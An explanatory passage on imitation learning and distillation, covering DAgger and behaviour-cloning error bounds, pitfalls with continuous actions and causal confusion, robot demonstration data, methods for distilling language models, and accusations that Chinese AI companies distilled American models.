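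The researchers also tried Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the teacher. Under behaviour cloning, Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The teacher always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so no demonstration covered what to do right next to one. With DAgger, the student reached those spots during training, and the teacher showed it how to get free. Mario then travelled about 3,000 units through stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units in length.

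DAgger made less difference in a handwriting test, where the student read a word letter by letter and used each guess to help with the next. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. The student's guesses affected only a small part of what it saw next, so a mistake had little chance to spread.

The guarantee for DAgger depends on how well the teacher could recover from a mistake. Let u be the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. After enough rounds, the student's expected loss is at most about uTe plus a constant, where e is now the error rate of the best single policy on all the data collected. If the teacher can always recover with a loss of three points, the main term in the example is 3 instead of 100. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the main term is again T²e.

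DAgger requires the teacher to be available throughout training and to supply actions for situations it would never have caused. Over twenty rounds of one lap each, the teacher must supply about 20,000 steering values. A chess engine can supply a move for any position, but a human teacher has to judge how far to turn a wheel while someone else is driving. The student must also act while it is still bad at the task, which is dangerous in a real car. The teacher can reduce this problem by taking control for some of the steps in early rounds. In the Mario test, halving the teacher's share after each round gave a slightly better result than handing over control at once, 3,030 units against 2,980.

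### A bound that does not grow with the length of the task

The T² in Ross and Bagnell's bound was long an argument for methods such as DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning with the −log P loss can avoid it. Their starting point is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

The symbols mean the following:

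- n is the number of demonstrations, each a complete run of T steps.
- Π is the class of policies that the student could end up with, and |Π| is the number of policies in it.
- δ is the chance that the demonstrations are so unrepresentative that the bound fails.
- log is the natural logarithm.
- D² is the *squared Hellinger distance* between the student's behaviour and the teacher's. For each possible run, take the square root of its probability under the teacher and under the student, and square the difference. D² is the sum over all runs. It is 0 if the two behave identically and 2 if they have no runs in common.

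With a million policies and δ = 0.05, |Π|/δ is 20 million, and its natural logarithm is about 16.8. With 1,000 demonstrations, the bound is 2 × 16.8/1,000, or about 0.034, for any value of T.

To see what 0.034 means in practice, suppose the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation. Foster and colleagues prove that the chance of the student departing from the teacher at any point in a run is then at most 4D², here about 13%. So if each run either succeeds or fails, the student's success rate is at most 13 percentage points below the teacher's, however many steps the task takes.

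The older argument starts from the error rate per step. It multiplies this by T because there are T chances to go wrong, and by T again because a mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. Foster and colleagues start from the chance that a run contains any mistake, so they only have to account for the points a mistake can lose. The −log P loss suits this approach because it scores complete runs. Its sum over the steps of a run is −log of the probability of the whole sequence of actions. When every step earns its own point, the total available still grows with T, and the student may lose up to 13 points out of 100. The bound then grows in proportion to T rather than T².

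All of this assumes that some policy in the student's class matches the teacher exactly. The kart student steers by a weighted sum of 1,425 colour values, which is unlikely to match a person's steering exactly. The guarantee therefore does not cover the kart test, and the student's failure there is not evidence against the guarantee.

The class must also stay the same size as the task gets longer, which is reasonable if the student uses the same weights at every step. If the student instead learned a separate policy for each of 100 steps, with a million options per step, the class would contain 10⁶⁰⁰ policies. With 1,000 demonstrations, the bound on D² would be about 2.8, which is useless because D² never exceeds 2.

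A million policies is also far fewer than a neural network can represent. The chess network described earlier has 270 million weights. If each could take 65,536 values, the bound would reach 0.034 only after about 180 billion demonstrations. Networks learn from far fewer, so counting policies is a poor way to estimate how many demonstrations a large network needs. Foster and colleagues also give versions of the bound for infinite classes of policies, and for one simple family with d weights, D² shrinks roughly as d/n.

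Randomness in the teacher's behaviour slows learning. If the teacher always acts the same way, the student's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the shortfall takes twice as many demonstrations. If the teacher acts randomly, the shortfall generally shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many.

Foster and colleagues also constructed a task with two situations and two actions in which the student's expected loss is at least proportional to T/n, even if the student can question the teacher as DAgger does. Therefore, when the assumptions hold, questioning the teacher cannot improve on behaviour cloning in general, although it can help when the student needs a separate policy for each step or cannot match the teacher. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the student's shortfall did not grow with episode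 length once the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

### When actions are continuous

Unlike a chess move, a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a student almost never matches the teacher exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when disturbances die out by themselves, both when nobody acts and when the teacher is in control, and when the teacher's actions change smoothly with the situation and involve no randomness. The result assumes that the student has only the demonstrations and does not know how the system responds to actions.

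They describe a family of such tasks in which a student can match the teacher's actions very closely in the situations the teacher meets. The student's error there, ε, shrinks as demonstrations are added. But for any method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth policy, with either no randomness or the same random noise everywhere, there is at least one task in the family where the student's loss when it acts over T steps is at least a constant times 1.05^T × ε, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

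The proof uses two systems, A and B, that look the same in the demonstrations because the teacher never goes off course in one particular direction. A student that copies the teacher must still react somehow if it drifts in that direction. If the strength of its reaction is *a*, and one parameter of the construction is set to 0.2, each step multiplies the drift by 1.2 + *a* in system A and by *a* − 0.95 in system B.

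System A's teacher uses a = −1.2 and system B's uses a = 0.95, so each would remove the drift in a single step. A student that uses the wrong value multiplies the drift by 2.15 at every step. The best compromise, a = −0.125, multiplies the drift by 1.075 per step in both systems, so it grows nearly 1,400-fold over 100 steps. A student that did nothing would be safe, because both systems settle by themselves, but it would not be imitating the teacher.

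Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a task of this kind. As training went on, the cloned policy got better at predicting the teacher's actions in demonstrations it hadn't trained on, but worse at the task itself. Random actions did better than any of the policies they trained. A good score on recorded data is therefore a poor guide to how such a policy will perform.

This is consistent with the result of Foster and colleagues, which is useful only if the student can match the teacher's actions exactly in most runs. A student that chooses from a list of moves can do so. Simchowitz and colleagues show that from n examples of a smooth curve, a student can predict the curve's height to within about 1/n, but the chance that a prediction is exactly right is zero. If teacher and student both act without randomness, a steering difference of a thousandth of a degree at every step means they have no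 runs in common, so D² takes its highest value, 2. Rounding the actions to fixed values would allow exact matches again, but the rounding errors could then grow.

The exponential growth is also a worst case. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments had continuous actions, and longer episodes did it no harm. Simchowitz and colleagues identify several ways out:

- The student can commit to a short sequence of actions and carry it out without looking, a technique called *action chunking*. While it isn't reacting, it cannot amplify its own drift, and a stable system has time to settle.
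- The student can use randomness that varies with the situation. A *diffusion policy*, which starts from random numbers and refines them into an action, can do this. In the simulations it did better than plain behaviour cloning, and combining it with chunking did better still.
- The policy can react abruptly instead of smoothly.
- The teacher's demonstrations can be spread out enough to cover the surroundings of its usual path, for instance because of small random disturbances. Plain behaviour cloning then works, and the bound on the loss grows only in proportion to T.
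- The student can know how the system responds to actions, and consider only policies that keep it stable.

Many robot learning systems already used chunking and diffusion policies, usually on the grounds that people do the same task in different ways. The theorem suggests that these techniques can help even when the teacher is consistent. They are not enough when the system is unstable without control, like a pole balanced on a hand. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can then double at every step for any student that learns only from demonstrations, whatever kind of policy it uses.

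### Misleading cues and hidden information

A student can also predict the teacher's actions well for the wrong reason. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called this *causal confusion* in 2019. They described a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A student that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on, even though braking causes the light. With the dashboard covered, the student has to learn from the road, where it can see the pedestrian who made the driver brake, so it can drive better with less information.

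Such a student can look excellent on recorded data. Suppose a drive has 10,000 steps and the driver brakes 20 times, for 50 steps each time. A student that just repeats the last action is wrong only when braking starts or stops, which happens 40 times, so its accuracy is 99.6%. But if it sets off without braking, it will never brake. More demonstrations of the same kind do not solve the problem, because the light is on whenever the driver is braking in those too. DAgger can help, because when the student drives towards a pedestrian with the light off, the teacher will tell it to brake.

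A different failure occurs when the teacher has information the student lacks. In the Mario test, the teacher had full access to the game's internal state and could calculate the exact result of each action. The student received only a grid of 22 by 22 cells around Mario. Two moments could look the same to the student while the teacher had good reason to jump in one and wait in the other. This may be part of why the DAgger student still fell short of the full stage, although its simple policy class probably contributed too.

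Demonstrations can fail when the teacher knows something the student can't see, such as which of two identical doors leads out. If the exit is equally likely to be behind either door, the student learns to pick each one half the time, so it is wrong half the time however many demonstrations it gets. Asking the teacher doesn't help either, because knowing today's exit doesn't help the student predict tomorrow's. The teacher also never shows how to try one door and then the other, which is the skill the student needs. No policy available to the student matches the teacher, so Foster and colleagues' main assumption fails. In robotics, one remedy is to have the operator work from the robot's own camera images instead of looking at the scene directly.

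### What robot demonstrations cost

The chess student in the first section learned from 15 billion evaluations by a program that could run day and night, but an hour of robot demonstrations usually takes a person at least an hour. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its π0 model in 2024 on about 10,000 hours of robot data. In November 2025 another company, Generalist AI, reported that it had 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data for its GEN-0 model and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At 2,000 working hours a year, 270,000 hours is 135 years of one person's work, and 10,000 hours a week would take 250 people working full time.

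Variety can matter as much as volume. In 2025, Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes, together with much more data from other robots and from the web. In unfamiliar homes, the model performed better as the number of homes in its training data rose. With about 100, it did nearly as well as a version trained on data from the test homes themselves. This fits the theory that a student runs into trouble in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

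Data from one robot is also hard to reuse on another. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, a July announcement from Google DeepMind, Parada (2026) described transferring skills between robot bodies as still extremely difficult. The company's On-Device 2 model can adapt to a new body with a few hours of data, much less than starting again would take.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released its most capable model for controlling robots so far, as Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced. It is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and instructions in words into movements. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks. Depending on the type of task, success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the previous model's in relative terms, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news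 report, gives figures for single tasks:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, with a second model tracking the overall job. According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company did not disclose the number of attempts or how long each took, so it is hard to judge how precise the 96% is. The remaining 4% matters a great deal on a production line because, if failures are independent, the robot has only an even chance of completing 17 tasks in a row.

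Practice can remove some of the failures that remain after imitation. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence described a version of its π0.6 model that learned from demonstrations and then practised on real robots. People stepped in to correct mistakes, much as in DAgger, and the training also included reinforcement learning, which can in principle make a model better than its demonstrators. The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

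## How much of a stronger language model's ability passes to a model trained on its answers?

Language models are far more convenient teachers than robot operators. A strong model can write a million worked answers in days, and the student model usually gets the same question as the teacher. At each step the student picks from a fixed list of tokens, so it can match the teacher exactly, which is almost impossible with a continuous value such as a steering angle. Even so, some students have come close to their teachers and others have ended up worse than before training.

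### Answers, probabilities and written reasoning

The simplest method is behaviour cloning on text, which adds up the −log P penalty over the teacher's answer:

loss on answers = −[log S(y₁) + log S(y₂) + … + log S(yₙ)]

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and S(y₁) is the probability the student gives to the first token. The probability it gives to each later token also depends on the answer's earlier tokens.

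A recorded answer contains only the tokens the teacher happened to write. Before writing each one, the teacher calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the student can train on all of these numbers. At each position,

loss on probabilities = −[T(a₁) log S(a₁) + T(a₂) log S(a₂) + …]

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary and T is the teacher's probability. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "therefore" 0.3 and "but" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the teacher wrote "so", the loss on the answer is −log 0.2, or 1.61, and training pushes the student towards "so" alone. The loss on probabilities is 1.40, and it reaches its minimum of 0.90 when the student's three numbers equal the teacher's. Over a very large number of recorded answers both losses favour the same student, but the probabilities convey in one position what would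 otherwise take many samples.

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named distillation in 2015 with this use of probabilities in mind. Most people now use the word for any training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, as the RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* explains. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls this broader practice training on synthetic data instead.

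The student can also copy written reasoning, which is a form of step copying. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, describe the usual procedure. The teacher writes a chain of thought and an answer for each question, engineers discard the cases where the answer is wrong, and the student trains on the rest. With r for the reasoning, y for the answer and x for the question, the loss for each example is

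loss on reasoning = −log S(r, y | x)

This is the same as the loss on answers, except that the text to be predicted also includes the working. Engineers seldom use full probabilities for this purpose, because companies that sell access to a model often don't release them, and because models from different families divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't correspond token for token.

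### Style without knowledge

In 2023 many developers trained small models on answers from ChatGPT and related models. Stanford's Alpaca, an early example, used 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens. The results looked impressive, and some developers concluded that a cheap copy could almost match the original.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20% before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The crowd workers had not noticed that the models picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout without its knowledge.

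Adding more imitation data made little difference, while starting from a larger student helped considerably. Imitation on a single task worked better. The same student scored 27% after training on 6,000 examples written for that kind of factual question. A few thousand answers can therefore teach one task fairly well, but they cover only a tiny part of what a large model learned from trillions of tokens.

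### Worked solutions from a reasoning model

The picture changed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes long chains of thought before it answers. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 of its examples, some 600,000 of them with reasoning, and used no reinforcement learning on the students. The AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, was one of the tests:

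| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached only 47%. At that size, training on a strong reasoning model's answers was far more effective.

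It is less clear how much of this skill came from the teacher. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made their s1 model (2025) by training a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family on just 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model. After 26 minutes of training on 16 processors, its score on the same competition rose from 26.7% to 50%. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples instead gave only a slightly higher score, 53.3%. The model trained on 1,000 examples reached 56.7% when the researchers made it reason for longer.

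A thousand solutions are too few to teach competition mathematics from scratch, so the student must have already learned most of what it needed. The examples seem to have taught it to work at length and check its work. *LIMO* (Yixin Ye and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading. After training on 817 examples, a student from the same Qwen generation scored 57.1% on the AIME. An older Qwen model of the same size, whose original training included less and poorer mathematics, scored only about 10% after training on the same examples. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so a single problem is worth about three points, but a 47-point difference is very unlikely to be chance.

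This helps explain why the 2025 results differ from those of 2023. Training on a stronger model's answers doesn't add a fact missing from the student's weights unless the answers contain it, but a habit learned from them, such as checking a calculation, applies to problems the examples didn't cover. The 2025 students were also much better models before this training.

### Who pays for the teacher?

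In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple worked out when distillation is a good use of compute. They trained students on teachers' full probabilities, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. They then fitted a formula that estimates how well a student will predict text, given its size, the amount of text it trains on and how well its teacher predicts text. The teacher's size affects the estimate only through how well the teacher predicts text.

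The compute has three parts. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, and training takes about three times as many, so

compute = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_S and N_T are the numbers of weights in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each trains on. The first term is the student's training, the second is the work of calculating the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, and the third is the teacher's own training.

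Suppose a student with 1 billion weights trains on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 10 billion weights and was trained on 200 billion tokens. Training the student takes 0.6 × 10²¹ operations, running the teacher on the student's tokens takes 2 × 10²¹, and training the teacher takes 12 × 10²¹. The total is about 24 times the compute of training the student alone, so the same compute could have trained the student without a teacher on 24 times as much text. If the teacher already exists, the project doesn't need the compute for training it. If twenty students share the teacher, each one's share of the teacher's training is 0.6 × 10²¹ operations, the same as the student's own training.

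Busbridge and colleagues concluded that distillation beats ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the student's training stays below a limit that rises with the student's size. Beyond that limit, a student trained directly on ordinary text catches up. Distillation therefore saves compute for a developer that already has a large model and wants several smaller ones, but a developer that has no teacher and wants one small model would use less compute by training it directly. Their scaling law covers a model's basic training on text, and does not predict how much a thousand worked solutions will help a model that has finished this stage.

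### When a stronger teacher makes a worse lesson

Busbridge and colleagues also found that as the teacher improved, the student improved at first and then got worse. This is called the *capacity gap*, and researchers had seen it in image recognition years earlier. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reported it in written reasoning, where students with up to 3 billion weights often learned more from short solutions or weaker teachers than from long solutions or stronger ones. A developer who accepts these findings as they stand has to try several teachers for each student, which is expensive.

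Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated those experiments with the same data but also compared each student with its own score before distillation, which the earlier work had not done. In most cases distillation had made the student worse, so the earlier experiments had mostly compared how much it harmed the students. The students were recent models that already reasoned well, and training on someone else's solutions may have made them forget some of what they knew or pushed them into an unfamiliar style. Kajitsuka and colleagues leave the cause open, though scores fell less for students whose weights changed less.

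The earlier experiments had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved. This isolates the quality of the reasoning but removes a strong teacher's main advantage, which is solving more problems and harder ones. Kajitsuka and colleagues instead kept every correct solution from each teacher. They chose 15 kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words or closing brackets, on which the teachers averaged over 30 percentage points more than the students.

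Distillation usually helped. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion weights, it helped consistently on 11 of the 15 tasks. Eight of those 11 showed signs of a capacity gap, with the smallest students doing better under the smaller teacher. When the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning, only two of ten tasks showed signs of this gap. Where one teacher was much better at the task than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's. Most of the benefit of a better teacher came from the larger number of correct examples, and little from better reasoning.

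Eight tasks out of eleven is too many to dismiss the capacity gap, but the results come mostly from single training runs with small test sets. It is still sensible to check that distillation improves the student at all, and then to prefer the stronger teacher if it is clearly better at the task.

### Can the student finish the teacher's solution?

A correct solution is of little use to a student model that cannot follow it. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether students could follow 1,000 verified solutions. They showed students the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each solution and let them complete it, with four attempts at each length. They called the success rate *prefix recovery*.

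| Student's weights | All solutions | Solutions hard for the smallest student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 71.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 85.5% | not given |
| 4 billion | 91.9% | 84.8% |

These percentages measure how often a student finishes a solution with help, not how much of the teacher's ability passes to it. A student may finish a solution because it could have solved the problem unaided, and one that finishes most solutions with help may still fail when it starts alone. The figures do explain why the same lesson suits one student and not another. In the hard group, the smallest model failed on about half of the solutions even with correct working in front of it, while the 4-billion-weight model completed most of them. Part of the rise in that group is probably a statistical effect, because the group consists of solutions on which the smallest model did badly, sometimes by bad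 luck.

Li and colleagues then asked which students gain from the teacher's full probabilities. Each student learned from the next larger model, with a loss called *reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or reverse KL:

reverse KL = S(a₁) log[S(a₁)/T(a₁)] + S(a₂) log[S(a₂)/T(a₂)] + …

The measure is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities, and it grows most when the student assigns a high probability to a token that the teacher considers unlikely. In the example with "so", "therefore" and "but", it is 0.59 because the student assigns "but" a higher probability than the teacher does.

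On a set of 581 competition problems, the student with 0.6 billion weights gained 4.3 percentage points and the one with 1.7 billion gained 2.6. The 4-billion student gained nothing, and the 8-billion one lost a point. In a programming test the gains shrank from 3.7 points to 0.6, but the test had only 164 problems, so these are differences of six problems and one. The teacher's probabilities did not help the larger students much, even though those students still failed many problems and had room to improve.

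### Learning from the student's own attempts

A student that trains only on the teacher's text never sees its own mistakes, and compounding error can carry it off course when it writes alone. On-policy distillation applies the idea behind DAgger to language models. Engineers repeat these steps:

1. The student writes a complete answer to a question.
2. The teacher reads the answer without writing anything, and calculates the probability it would have given to each token the student chose.
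3. For each token, the computer calculates log T − log S, the difference between the logarithms of the teacher's and the student's probabilities.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive difference more likely and those with a negative difference less likely.
5. The updated student writes new answers.

If the student in the earlier example writes "but", the difference is log 0.1 − log 0.5, or −1.61, so "but" becomes less likely. If it writes "so", the difference is +1.10. Averaged over the student's own choices, the difference is −0.59, the negative of the reverse KL.

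Reinforcement learning gives a whole answer one score, even if it is thousands of tokens long. On-policy distillation uses the teacher's probabilities to score every token, so the student learns which steps to change. In its 2025 report on the Qwen3 models, Alibaba's Qwen team compared the two methods on a student with 8 billion weights that had already trained on written answers and scored 55% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours, about a tenth of the time. That figure excludes the time spent training the teacher.

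In October 2025 Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reported similar savings for a student of the same size. After training on 400,000 written solutions, the student scored 60%, and the company estimated that it would need about 2 million to reach 70%. On-policy distillation reached 70% in about 150 training steps. The company said this took about a ninth of the compute of training on 2 million solutions if they already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher still had to write them. Both ratios depend on the estimate of 2 million, which nobody tested by training on that many.

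The method needs the probability that the teacher assigns to text the student wrote. Developers can calculate this for their own models and for *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. They usually cannot get it for a rival's closed model, which returns only finished text. A company that copies a competitor through its public service therefore mostly cannot use the cheapest form of copying.

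### Bad advice from a good teacher

On-policy distillation also assumes that a teacher that solves problems well can guide a student well partway through the student's solution. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, had a teacher with 4 billion weights continue solutions that a smaller student had begun. The teacher was substantially less accurate than when it worked alone, even when the student had written only a little. The teacher tends to build on mistakes already in the text.

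They therefore trained the teacher for the job. It practised continuing the student's unfinished solutions by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. It then sometimes took over for a stretch while the student was writing, and it scored the whole text. Averaged over eight mathematics tests, a student with 1.7 billion weights scored as follows:

| Training | Average score |
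|---|---|
| None | 22.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 30.8% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 39.4% |
| On-policy distillation with a prepared teacher | 47.7% |

The best student took 16.4 hours of processor time to train, not counting the time spent preparing the teacher. A developer can use one teacher for several students, because the same teacher also improved a model with 0.6 billion weights whose attempts it had never been trained on.

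Advice can also be correct but too hard for the student to follow. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, weight each piece of advice by its *advantage*, the difference it makes to the student's own chance of success. Suppose the student is halfway through a problem and would succeed 50% of the time if it continued its own way. The teacher suggests switching to a method that the teacher can complete reliably, but the student would succeed with it only 20% of the time. The advantage is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so training discourages the switch. Advice that raises the student's chance to 70% has an advantage of +0.2, so training encourages it.

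Measuring this directly would mean trying every suggestion and letting the student finish from there. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead estimate it from answers the student has already written. If an answer is right, training reinforces its tokens, especially those the teacher also favoured, and discourages the teacher's alternatives. If the answer is wrong, training does the reverse.

Weighted on-policy distillation scored 2.4 points higher on AIME 2024 than the other methods Sabbaghi and colleagues tried, using a student with 1.7 billion weights and a teacher with 4 billion. On a set of programming problems, the weighted version kept improving during training while the ordinary version made little progress. The ordinary version still did better on one of the final tests. Sabbaghi and colleagues also proved that one common form of on-policy distillation can lower a student's success rate even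 when the teacher is stronger. The gains are modest, but the proof undermines the assumption that a student should always move closer to a better model.

### Distillation between companies

Developers routinely distil their own models, but distilling a competitor's is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, the American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, against its terms of service. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the questions focused on reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can supply the score for reinforcement learning. Answers collected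 from one version of a model capture only that version, so a copier has to collect new answers to copy the next. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within a day.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the copying achieved. Alpaca's examples averaged about 190 tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, a public set of reasoning examples from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and, by the RLHF Book's estimate, about 10 billion tokens, or some 8,300 per prompt. At those lengths, 16 million exchanges would contain between 3 and 130 billion tokens. Even the upper figure is less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used in the basic training of DeepSeek's V3 model. But it is more than ten times the size of OpenThoughts 3, and s1 had shown that a thousand well-chosen examples can substantially improve a model's reasoning.

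In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign in a letter seen by Reuters. Alibaba had not responded when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered the accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In September, OpenAI similarly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

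Earlier that month, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI had gone further in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of copied data. DeepSeek had stated in its own report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

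Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek did its copying for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Neither model can have contributed to the original R1, which came out in January 2025, though DeepSeek may have used them for later versions.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. China's foreign ministry called the US accusations of malicious distillation unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technology. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United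 States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

Moonshot employee Randy Xian had answered an earlier accusation from a White House adviser by pointing out that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 15 July. Xian joked that training a leading model in 15 days would be a world record. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, also quotes outside researchers who saw no evidence for the accusation. Given Xian's dates, it is very unlikely that Fable 5 supplied the bulk of K3's training. A late round of training on its answers was still possible, since a round like s1's takes less than half an hour once the examples exist.

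### How much does copying explain?

Anthropic says the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends significantly on capabilities taken from American models. It has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with these companies and has long supported limits on chip exports to China. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, similarly argues that engineering alone did not produce China's apparent gains in efficiency.

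Several independent writers think copying explains less of a student model's ability. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that answers from leading models are excellent for starting a student on reasoning, but that Chinese companies would not slow down much without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to these answers would temporarily set back some companies, mainly the smaller independent ones, because large technology firms have valuable data of their own. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* adds that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to teach, so a good student is no longer a sign that someone copied Claude or GPT.

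According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used text from Kimi K2.5, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, in an early stage of training its Inkling model. This was legal because Kimi's weights are open, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models' answers.

None of these writers can measure the effect directly. That would take two versions of the same model, trained with and without the copied answers, and only the companies concerned could make them. What outsiders can measure is the distance between open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and the leading closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the day each open model's weights came out and counted back to the day a public closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests:

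| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Epoch AI, a research group that has its own index, estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

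Raschka's dates imply that Claude Fable 5 was first available around 9 June, three weeks earlier than Xian said. Moonshot would then have had about five weeks with it before K3's launch.

A short lag is consistent with the claim that Moonshot learned from Claude, but is only weak evidence for that claim. Meta's Llama was only 71 days behind in 2024, and Meta is not among the companies accused of this. Companies that read the same research and buy similar data would also follow one another closely. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on 17 benchmarks when the questions were public, and eight to ten months when they were private. A model trained on a stronger model's answers to familiar kinds of question would show this pattern, but so would any model whose developers had tuned it to the public tests.

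## How much of a chess or Go program's strength can be copied without its search?

A language model trained on another model's worked solutions can still write out long working before it answers, but a chess network that picks its move in one forward pass does the same fixed amount of calculation for an obvious recapture as for a position that a strong engine would study for minutes. Chess and Go therefore show how much skill a student can gain by copying only a teacher's moves and evaluations, without the search that produced them.

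### What the search does

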